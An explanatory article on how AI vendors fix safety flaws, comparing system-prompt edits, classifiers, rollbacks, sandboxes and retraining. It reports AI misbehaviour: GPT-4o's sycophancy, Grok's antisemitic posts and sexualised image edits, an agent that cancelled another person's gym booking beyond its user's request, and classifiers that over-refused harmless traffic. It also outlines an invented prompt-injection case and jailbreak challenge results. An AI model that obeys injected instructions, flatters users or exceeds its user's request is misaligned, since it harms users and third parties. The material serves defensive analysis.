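# Patching around an AI model or fixing the model: how vendors respond to safety flaws

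## What a deployed AI product consists of and where a flaw can be fixed

An AI product such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a model and the ordinary software around it. The model is a large neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers called weights. The software gives the model its instructions, passes it the user's text, screens its inputs and outputs, and carries out the actions its output calls for. When the product does something unsafe, the vendor can train the model further, which changes the weights, or leave the weights as they are and change the surrounding software. Vendors do both, and the choice affects how soon the fix arrives, which customers it reaches and what remains broken.

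The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Under Recital 97, in the text published as *AI Act Documents*, models are essential components of AI systems but not systems in themselves, because a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that this matters because laws like the AI Act try to give model providers and system providers different obligations, and the two may be different companies.

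### One request from start to finish

In an invented example, Dana, who runs a small firm, asks her email assistant to go through her inbox and deal with anything routine. A message from a stranger contains an instruction near the bottom to forward the file of staff salaries to an outside address, and the assistant forwards it.

Dana's assistant is an agent, a model that takes a series of actions with tools to finish a task. *SoK* (2026), an overview of attacks on agents, describes the usual loop: plan, select a tool, run it, update the record of what has happened, and repeat until the goal is met, the budget runs out or the model refuses. The scaffold is the software that runs this loop and holds the model's instructions, memory and tools.

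The scaffold places a system prompt before Dana's text. This is a set of standing instructions that she normally never sees, and its author can rewrite it in minutes. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared the prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude apps. A long ban on reproducing lyrics appeared with Claude Fable 5.1 within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company. Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. Anthropic had also revised the prompt for an older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, three months after the original, without releasing a new version of the model. But such a change reaches only one product. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that these updates do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies build on Claude. If Dana bought her assistant from one of those companies,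 that company writes the instructions and has to make the change itself.

An input classifier may come next. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that labels requests or answers as allowed or blocked. Its operator can change the blocking threshold within hours. Retraining the classifier on new examples takes longer, but far less time than retraining the main model. Dana's request is innocent, so a classifier that screens only what she types will let it through. The classifier would also have to screen the mail the assistant opens.

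The model then produces its output. Only a company that holds the model's weights can retrain them, which commonly takes weeks or months. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually writes its description of intended behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do, which gives a rough idea of the delay.

An output classifier checks the result before it goes any further. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a product that checks both input and output. A monitor examines the text and images that go into the image generator, then the finished picture, and can block at either point. The vendor can adjust the output check as quickly as the input check. But Dana's assistant has written a tool call rather than a paragraph for her to read, and a classifier built to catch hate speech or weapons advice isn't designed to stop one.

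A tool call is a piece of structured text that software can execute. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model generates a message addressed to a named tool, the tool runs, and its response is added to the conversation as a new message, after which the model runs again. The model therefore only writes a request to send an email, and the scaffold sends it. The developer of the scaffold chooses which tools exist and can withdraw one with an ordinary software update. The *Model Spec* also ranks OpenAI's own rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's above the user's. Text returned by a tool has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it some. Under that ranking, the stranger's line is only information about what the email contains, so forwarding the file clearly departs from intended behaviour.

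Before the scaffold runs the call, a permission check compares it with a list of rules. The check allows some actions, blocks others, and holds the rest for the user's approval. Users can often edit these rules, and their changes take effect immediately. *Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes how user approval becomes a weaker safeguard in practice, because people who face repeated requests scrutinise them less and rarely take back a permission they granted under a deadline.

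The sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Whoever runs the agent can usually tighten these limits in minutes, but building the sandbox is an engineering project. The sandbox could block all access to the salary file, but blocking outgoing mail as well would make the assistant useless.

Logs record all of this, and a monitor may read them in real time. For GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews the agent's written reasoning and actions and can pause or end the conversation. Because the monitor runs while the agent works, a harmful action can finish before the monitor intervenes. The vendor can change the monitor's thresholds without changing the model.

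Account rules are the last layer and can take effect at the next request. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company can block an end user's identifier on all future requests to GPT-5, and a developer's whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. Dana has broken no rule, though, and the stranger who wrote the message may not be a customer.

### Why a vendor cannot edit one behaviour

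In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of data, and each error shifts the weights slightly. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists public internet data, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers, and it filters this data partly with safety classifiers. Later training adjusts the weights further, using examples of good answers and scores that reward some outputs and penalise others. The trained model contains no line reading "forward files when an email asks" that a vendor could delete, as a programmer would, knowing exactly what had been removed. The weights that produce the forwarding also affect the model's behaviour on many other inputs, including when Dana does want a file forwarded. The vendor can only choose new examples and scores, train the model again, and test the result. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models still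 depart from the intended behaviour: training lags behind the written rules, it can accidentally teach the wrong thing, it never covers every situation, and a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, add that training often overshoots, so that the model also refuses harmless requests.

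### Two kinds of repair, and a test to separate them

A model-level fix adjusts the model's weights through further training to try to change what the model tends to do. An external safeguard is any protection that leaves the weights unchanged.

To find out which of them removed a failure, a tester can rerun the failed case on the product's current weights without the protections around them. If the failure returns, the protection was external. In Dana's case, the tester would give the model the same inbox and a dummy mail tool, with no special instructions or filters, and see whether it writes the forwarding call. Because a model's output varies, the tester needs to measure the failure rate over many runs. The tester also needs the old weights' rate for comparison, since a failure that was always rare may simply not appear by chance.

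OpenAI ran many of its safety evaluations of Astra without its production safeguards, to measure the model's underlying behaviour. In one set of tests, it ran agents using the same weights with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user. The agents worked in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions.

| Rate of unintended outcomes | Without the policy | With the policy |
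|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (earlier model), all types | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all types | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, data leaks | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The written policy removed more than half of Sol's bad outcomes but few of Astra's, and it made no visible difference to Astra's data leaks, the problem Dana faces. Astra had most of its advantage without the policy, so that part comes from the weights. It is harder to tell how much came from safety training, because the two models also differ in other ways. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so these rates don't describe ordinary office use.

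Some repairs are partly external and partly in the model. A system prompt is external by the test, since the old behaviour can return once someone deletes it, but it works only because the model was trained to follow instructions. According to Ramnauth and colleagues, prompts cannot guarantee compliance. A prompt that suits one model may also hamper another. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that the company made this cut to its coding agent's prompt because its newer models did better with fewer instructions. OpenAI's confirmation policy is also partly in the model, because the company trained Astra to follow it.

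A rollback fits neither definition. The vendor replaces the current weights with an older set, so the weights in the product change, but nobody trains anything. The rollback doesn't repair the flawed weights, and the product loses the newer version's improvements along with the flaw.

Astra's safeguard depends on both the model and an account rule. OpenAI trained a second, stricter refusal boundary into the model's weights, and the rule switches it on for accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.

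### Repairing the forwarded file

Nearly every layer offers some way to stop Dana's assistant from sending the salary file, and each leaves something open.

| Place | Possible repair | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Add a rule against obeying instructions found in mail | A cleverly worded message may still work; other products built on the same model lack the rule |
| Input classifier | Screen incoming mail for hidden instructions | Wordings that it misses, and harmless mail that it blocks |
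| Model | Train on mail that contains commands the assistant should ignore | Attacks unlike the training examples |
| Choice of weights | Roll back to a version that ignored such messages | No help if every version obeys them; later improvements go |
| Output classifier | Check outgoing mail for confidential material | Material that it fails to recognise; the model still makes the attempt |
| Tools | Remove the forwarding tool | The assistant can copy the figures into a reply; Dana loses a feature |
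| Permission check | Ask Dana before mail goes to a new address | Dana may approve without reading; a hijacked familiar address passes |
| Sandbox | Put the salary file out of reach | Every file that the assistant still needs |
| Monitoring | Stop the session when a transfer looks wrong | The file may already have left |
| Account rules | Block the sender | The sender returns under another address |

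Only the training repair carries over to every product that uses the model, including those whose developers have never heard of Dana, but it is also the hardest to complete. In OpenAI's internal tests of hostile instructions in outside content, the share of attacks the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. The security company Gray Swan ran a harder test, with 1,810 selected attacks, and estimated that an attacker with fifteen tries per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time with Astra, compared with 27.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol. A stranger could easily make that many tries, since sending fifteen emails takes almost no money or effort.

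Removing the salary file from the sandbox, by contrast, protects that file whatever the model does, but protects nothing else. Developers therefore combine repairs. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth and describes safeguards at training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. Combining repairs helps most when they fail on different cases, so OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on dangerous biology separately from the classifiers that screen the same subject.

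### Who or what caused the harm

How useful each fix is also depends on where the problem started. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), written for an early agent that used a web browser, sorted risks into harmful tasks (misuse by the user), prompt injections (manipulation by a third party) and model mistakes (misbehaviour by the model). The boundaries between these categories are debatable. OpenAI's *Model Spec* puts an assistant that obeys a malicious website and one that misunderstands its task in the same category, misaligned goals.

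In misuse, the user wants the harm. Suppose a departing employee with access to Dana's account tells the assistant to send the salary file to a competitor. If the assistant refuses, the employee may try a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a system to do what its safeguards should prevent. Input classifiers help a lot here because the harmful intent is often visible in the request, and account rules help a lot because the person responsible has an account. Asking the user for permission doesn't help, because the employee will click yes.

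Dana's original case is manipulation. The stranger's line is a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in outside content that make an agent do something its user did not ask for. Rathee and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and use "direct" for malicious instructions in the user's own message, which overlaps with jailbreaking. Suspending Dana's account would punish the victim. Because she also wants the attack to fail, a confirmation request can work if she reads it. Limits on files and recipients still apply even when the model follows the injected instructions.

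An AI agent can misbehave without anyone intending harm. *AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) retells an Australian news report about a man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his agent, which ran on Claude, whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking service did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it tested the weakness by removing the person at the front of the queue. The man had not asked for that and told it to undo the cancellation, but it could not. A filter for hostile text would not have helped, because there was no hostile text to find. Training could address this kind of behaviour directly, and a permission check on cancellations would have contained it. Lu and Bengio list the case under failures of both the model and the surrounding system. One of the system failures was in the gym's booking service, which no AI vendor could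 have fixed.

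## Changing instructions, rolling back and limiting features after chatbot failures

When a chatbot misbehaves in public, its vendor usually wants to stop the behaviour within days, which is too soon for retraining. The vendor can instead rewrite the system prompt, return to an older set of weights, or restrict the feature that caused the problem.

Microsoft restricted the chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, soon after opening it to testers. In some long conversations the chatbot had insulted or threatened them, and it had urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long sessions confused the underlying model. On 17 February it limited each conversation to five turns (a turn is one question and its answer) and each user to fifty turns a day. Microsoft could do this without changing the model's weights. The cap ended conversations before the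 point where trouble tended to start, but it also cut off long conversations that would have gone well. Microsoft began raising the limit four days later.

On 22 February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating any images of people after users found that it drew racially diverse groups when asked for German soldiers of 1943. Google said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The pause blocked accurate pictures of people as well as false ones. Google restored the feature in August with a newer image model, at first only for paying subscribers.

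### GPT-4o, from a prompt edit to retraining

OpenAI tried nearly every kind of repair on what began as one problem. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to agree with users at the expense of truth or good advice. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness, and it supplied several, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

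By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was a failure. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which it said was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, though it published no figures on how well this worked. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. Unlike the prompt edit, the rollback took the flattering model out of ChatGPT, along with any improvements the update had made in handling memory and using fresher data.

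In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second explanation, on 2 May, described reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which several reward signals score the model's answers. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

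The second account also described what OpenAI's tests had missed. The new model did well in the standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, but the trial was poorly suited to finding this flaw because it again measured whether people liked the answers. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression, and it launched the model because the user trial had gone well. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to treat bad behaviour of this sort as a reason to block a launch.

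The rollback ended the April episode, but it couldn't remove sycophancy from the older GPT-4o, and OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for some time. In its May account, OpenAI also conceded that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A model that agrees too readily is most dangerous to people who are delusional, suicidal or dependent on it, and OpenAI's later repairs focused on those users.

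The next repair was external to the model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, announced that the company would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and in OpenAI's tests they applied its safety guidelines more consistently. By late September OpenAI was testing this routing, and some GPT-4o users complained. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system decided message by message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked.

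Routing doesn't change any model's weights, but it helps only if the second model has learned to answer better. (For dangerous requests, by contrast, vendors often fall back to a less capable model.) Routing also depends on recognising the right messages, which are very rare. OpenAI later estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of all others, then in 100,000 messages it would catch nine of the ten that mattered and also flag about a hundred harmless ones. A false positive inconveniences the user much less than a refusal would, because the user still gets an answer, though from a model they did not pick.

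In its September plan, OpenAI also promised parental controls within a month. Parents would be able to link their account to the account of a child aged 13 or over, turn off features such as memory, and be notified when the system detected acute distress. Rules for age-appropriate answers would be on by default. By October, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) listed parental controls among the company's protections, along with a more protected version of ChatGPT for users the company identified as under 18.

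On 3 October OpenAI deployed a retrained version of GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI, 2025). The company had written detailed guides to good and bad answers in sensitive conversations. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating different models' answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three sets of results.

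| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired answers in real use | Fall compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Automated test score, August GPT-5 → October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

An "undesired" answer is one that falls short of OpenAI's guides in any respect, so many of these answers may have been only slightly wrong. The automated tests showed the largest improvements. On psychosis and mania, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a cut of almost 90%, while clinicians counted only 39% fewer undesired answers. Different baselines may explain some of the gap, since the automated tests used the August version of GPT-5 and the clinicians used GPT-4o. But the automated tests also grade answers against the same guides that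 OpenAI used in training, and a model can learn to satisfy a guide without improving as much by a clinician's standards. The clinicians agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases.

The figures from real use are harder to credit to the retraining alone. For self-harm and suicide, OpenAI attributes the 65% fall to both the improved model and additional safeguards. The automated scores are better evidence about the model, but OpenAI chose difficult conversations for those tests, so an 8% failure rate there is a poor guide to ordinary use. Small percentages still matter with so many users. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 750,000 people at the 500 million weekly users it had reported that spring.

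After the retraining, OpenAI added another fix outside the model. In May 2026 it described "safety summaries" of earlier context, which help ChatGPT recognise a risk that becomes clear only over many messages. In OpenAI's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries. Sycophancy has persisted elsewhere in the industry. Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

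### Grok and the lines in its prompt

xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, has several times traced a failure to Grok's instructions. On 14 May 2025 Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt that directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. As The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes, the company had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. It reversed the change, and, according to IT-Online, it began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every edit.

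Publishing Grok's prompts did not prevent a worse failure two months later. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI added an instruction over the first weekend of July telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Late on Monday 7 July, a separate software update reactivated a set of old instructions. The next day Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the weekend's instruction the same day and paused Grok's replies that evening. The old instructions had been live for 16 hours.

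To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking how Grok's replies changed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the three lines xAI identified. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its answer, and the third told it to write engaging, humanlike replies. When a thread contained hate speech, these lines led Grok to produce more of it. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

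In its apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". That fairly describes what had changed, since the same weights had behaved differently before the update, but it is less convincing as a full explanation. None of the three lines mentions Hitler or Jews, and a model trained to resist hate speech more strongly could have written a blunt, engaging reply without praising Hitler. By xAI's own account, the lines steered Grok to ignore its "core values" to engage the user, so those values constrained its output rather weakly.

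Within days, the name MechaHitler came back in xAI's newly released model, Grok 4. On 15 July, Willison (2025) recorded two problems that xAI had found in the model. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the internet, found the jokes about MechaHitler and gave that as its answer. When asked for its opinion on an issue, it sometimes looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, who owns the company. xAI edited the prompt in response to both problems, telling Grok to rely on its own independent analysis and to distrust outside sources about its identity, behaviour or preferences. It later added the words "even when asked" to the second instruction, which suggests that the first wording did not cover every case.

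### Why vendors start with the prompt

The software doesn't force a model to prioritize its system prompt over the other text it receives. In July 2025, the posts in a thread could outweigh Grok's other instructions, partly because those instructions included one to match the posts. A prompt edit can also cause problems its author didn't anticipate. Someone at xAI presumably wrote the line about tone to make replies less stilted. The later instruction to distrust outside sources about Grok probably makes it worse at answering reasonable questions about news coverage of Grok.

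Vendors start there anyway because the work takes hours and they can undo it. They can also find the fault much more easily than in training. xAI tested its instructions line by line and identified three as the cause within the week. A week after releasing an update that made its model flatter users, OpenAI could say only that each of several training changes "may have played a part". But a careless or unauthorised edit to the instructions can spread just as quickly as a fix, as xAI's did in May.

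In 2026, OpenAI used a prompt edit as a stopgap for a much less serious flaw, its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Investigators later found that the optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The reward signal for that personality had tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, and some of the model's answers that mentioned goblins ended up in later training data.

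OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers without any change to its weights. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction against mentioning such creatures to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* lists the forbidden creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

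OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin instruction, for users who want the creatures back, so anyone can check whether the habit returns. The company changed the reward and the data so that later models would not need the instruction, but its April post gives no results from a model trained after those changes. Goblins are harmless, but OpenAI had made the same kind of mistake as with GPT-4o. In both cases a reward signal favoured something its designers had not intended, and OpenAI used a quick fix outside the model for a problem in the weights that only further training could correct.

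### Limits on Grok's image editing

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users discovered that they could post a photograph of a real person and have Grok undress the person or put them in a bikini. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a statistical model to estimate that Grok had made just over three million sexualised images, including images of men and children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 of these were child sexual abuse material.

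xAI first restricted who could use the feature. On 9 January 2026 Grok began telling X users that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images, but Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) found that the separate Grok app still generated pictures for free. On 14 January X announced stronger limits, which Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, describes. The Grok account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X would also block users from generating such images of real people in places where they were illegal.

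X spoke of "technological measures" and did not say whether anyone had retrained the model. The limits varied by the user's country and by the part of the product, which suggests that most of the repair was made outside the model. Retraining a shared model would have changed its behaviour everywhere it was used.

Outside testers soon found the gaps. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reported that a think tank had found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of the user-generated Grok content it analysed in mid-January. Nine reporters then tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) by uploading clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asking Grok to make the images sexually provocative or humiliating. They often told Grok that the person pictured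 had not consented.

The fuller text in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%). With so few requests, a drop of that size could easily be due to chance, and xAI did not answer questions about whether it had changed anything between the rounds.

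The reporters also found that Grok's public account on X no longer produced the same flood of images. The restriction had therefore worked on the public account, where the pictures had spread fastest, but the chatbot could still make them in private. Grok described a request as inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it gave a generic error, didn't respond, or drew a different person. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama were given the same or nearly the same requests and refused them all, usually with a warning about consent. The test compared finished products, so it doesn't show whether those refusals came from the models' training or from separate filters.

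The problem continued into the summer. In April, X's safety team said it prohibited users from generating explicit deepfakes without consent or using its tools to undress real people. But by June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* was reporting such images and videos on Grok's own website. They disappeared after reporters asked about them. Removing images does not prevent users from generating more, and a ban in the terms of use depends on someone noticing violations. The European Commission opened an investigation into X on 26 January, which was still unresolved in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new bans will help much unless regulators enforce existing rules, and argues that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake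 of speed, edginess and market value.

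## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A classifier lets a vendor block requests and answers case by case, whereas switching off a feature blocks even its harmless uses. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of how it makes its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A few detailed answers on these subjects could do enormous harm.

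### From written rules to a working filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules about what the product may and may not help with. The rules on chemical weapons permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted topics matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a classifier trained only on forbidden material would tend to block anything resembling it.

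A language model without safety training then writes the training examples, because an ordinary model would refuse to write the harmful ones. The model produces requests for every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic then translates and rewords the examples, and recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. It also adds harmless queries from contractors.

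Anthropic uses these examples to train two classifiers, each adapted from an existing Claude model. The input classifier scores the user's whole request. The output classifier has to work with incomplete text because Claude's answers appear on the screen as the model writes them. After every token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability *p* that the complete answer will be harmful. During training, the penalty for each estimate is −log *p* if the full answer is harmful and −log(1 − *p*) if it is harmless, so confident mistakes are penalized much more than hesitant ones. Anthropic gradually shifts from penalizing the current estimate to penalizing the highest one so far, because a decision to stop an answer can't be reversed in the finished product.

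The last step is to set each classifier's threshold, the score above which the product blocks a request or answer. Anthropic tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. One limit was that the refusal rate could rise by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Once deployed, the input classifier can stop a request before the model answers it, and the output classifier can cut off an answer partway through.

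### How the first generation did

Anthropic first let outsiders attack a prototype. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a subject. Participants worked on ten forbidden questions for more than 3,000 hours, by Anthropic's estimate, and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which is far too much for a real product.

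A sample of these attacks gives a rough comparison of training and filtering. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and the safety-trained model to about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The comparison overstates the classifiers' advantage because they also refused a lot of ordinary traffic. An improved pair did even better while refusing about 1.74% of traffic, but nobody had designed these attacks to get past that pair.

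To make the filter practical, Anthropic expanded the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model for the classifiers. It then used automatically generated jailbreaks, including 5,681 that relied on methods absent from the training data, to test a version that covered only chemical weapons. Without the classifiers, 86% of the attacks succeeded. That rate is high partly because Anthropic had discarded any prompt that failed against a model without safety training. With the classifiers, 4.4% succeeded, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper. The classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that worked on the model, but did not change the model's own tendency to answer them.

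The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 more refusals, too few to rule out chance, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The prototype's success against human attackers is only weak evidence about this more permissive version, and the results of a public challenge in February 2025 were less encouraging. Anthropic invited anyone to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers. The system held for five days, but in the last two days of the week four entrants got all eight answers, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers, because an automatic grader told them when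 an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a live service it could have retrained them on the successful attacks.

The main advantage of a classifier over a model-level fix is that the vendor can update it without retraining the model. To cover a new danger, the vendor edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers. It can also test a new classifier on recorded attacks without waiting for a new model. But the software that connects the classifier to the product needs testing too. During the prototype trial, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a coding mistake, which had let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier flagged the answer.

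### The staged version of 2026

The first generation of classifiers scored requests and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past it by splitting harmful content into innocent-looking pieces, or by getting answers that looked harmless without the request. These disguises made the model less capable. On a test of very difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. A degraded answer is less useful to an attacker, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a method that weakens the model even less.

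Anthropic's remedy was an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the request. It was more robust than the old pair but cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, Anthropic added a cheaper classifier that screens every exchange first and passes on only the suspicious ones. The vendor can make this first check very sensitive because a false alarm there uses a little computing time but doesn't block the answer.

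In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. As a model writes, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which it needs anyway to choose the next token. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score. In an example that Cunningham and colleagues work out for an open model, this takes about 20,000 times less computation than running even a small separate classifier. During training they average the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word does not set off the alarm. When the score crosses a threshold, the product also runs a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two:

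final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone, apparently because the two parts make different mistakes. The probe is still an external safeguard, since it uses the model's activations without changing its weights. But a probe trained on one model's activations would probably need retraining for the next model, so the vendor loses some of the independence from the model that made classifiers convenient.

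| Design | High-risk flaws found | Attack attempts | Share of live traffic refused | Running cost (first generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The newer classifiers add much less computing than the original ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an increase of roughly 1%, which is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%.

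Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's 87% figure suggests. For a month from 1 December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording what it would have blocked, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But in the later paper, the first-generation design refused only 0.073% of live traffic, and the drop from that figure is about a third. Both versions without the probe refused less than the final one.

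The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk flaw, an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. At the first generation's rate they would have found three or four, so luck could explain much of the difference. They found no universal jailbreak. Participants in the bounty programme also found none in the two-stage system without the probe, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and a lot of effort.

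### Rare harm and frequent false alarms

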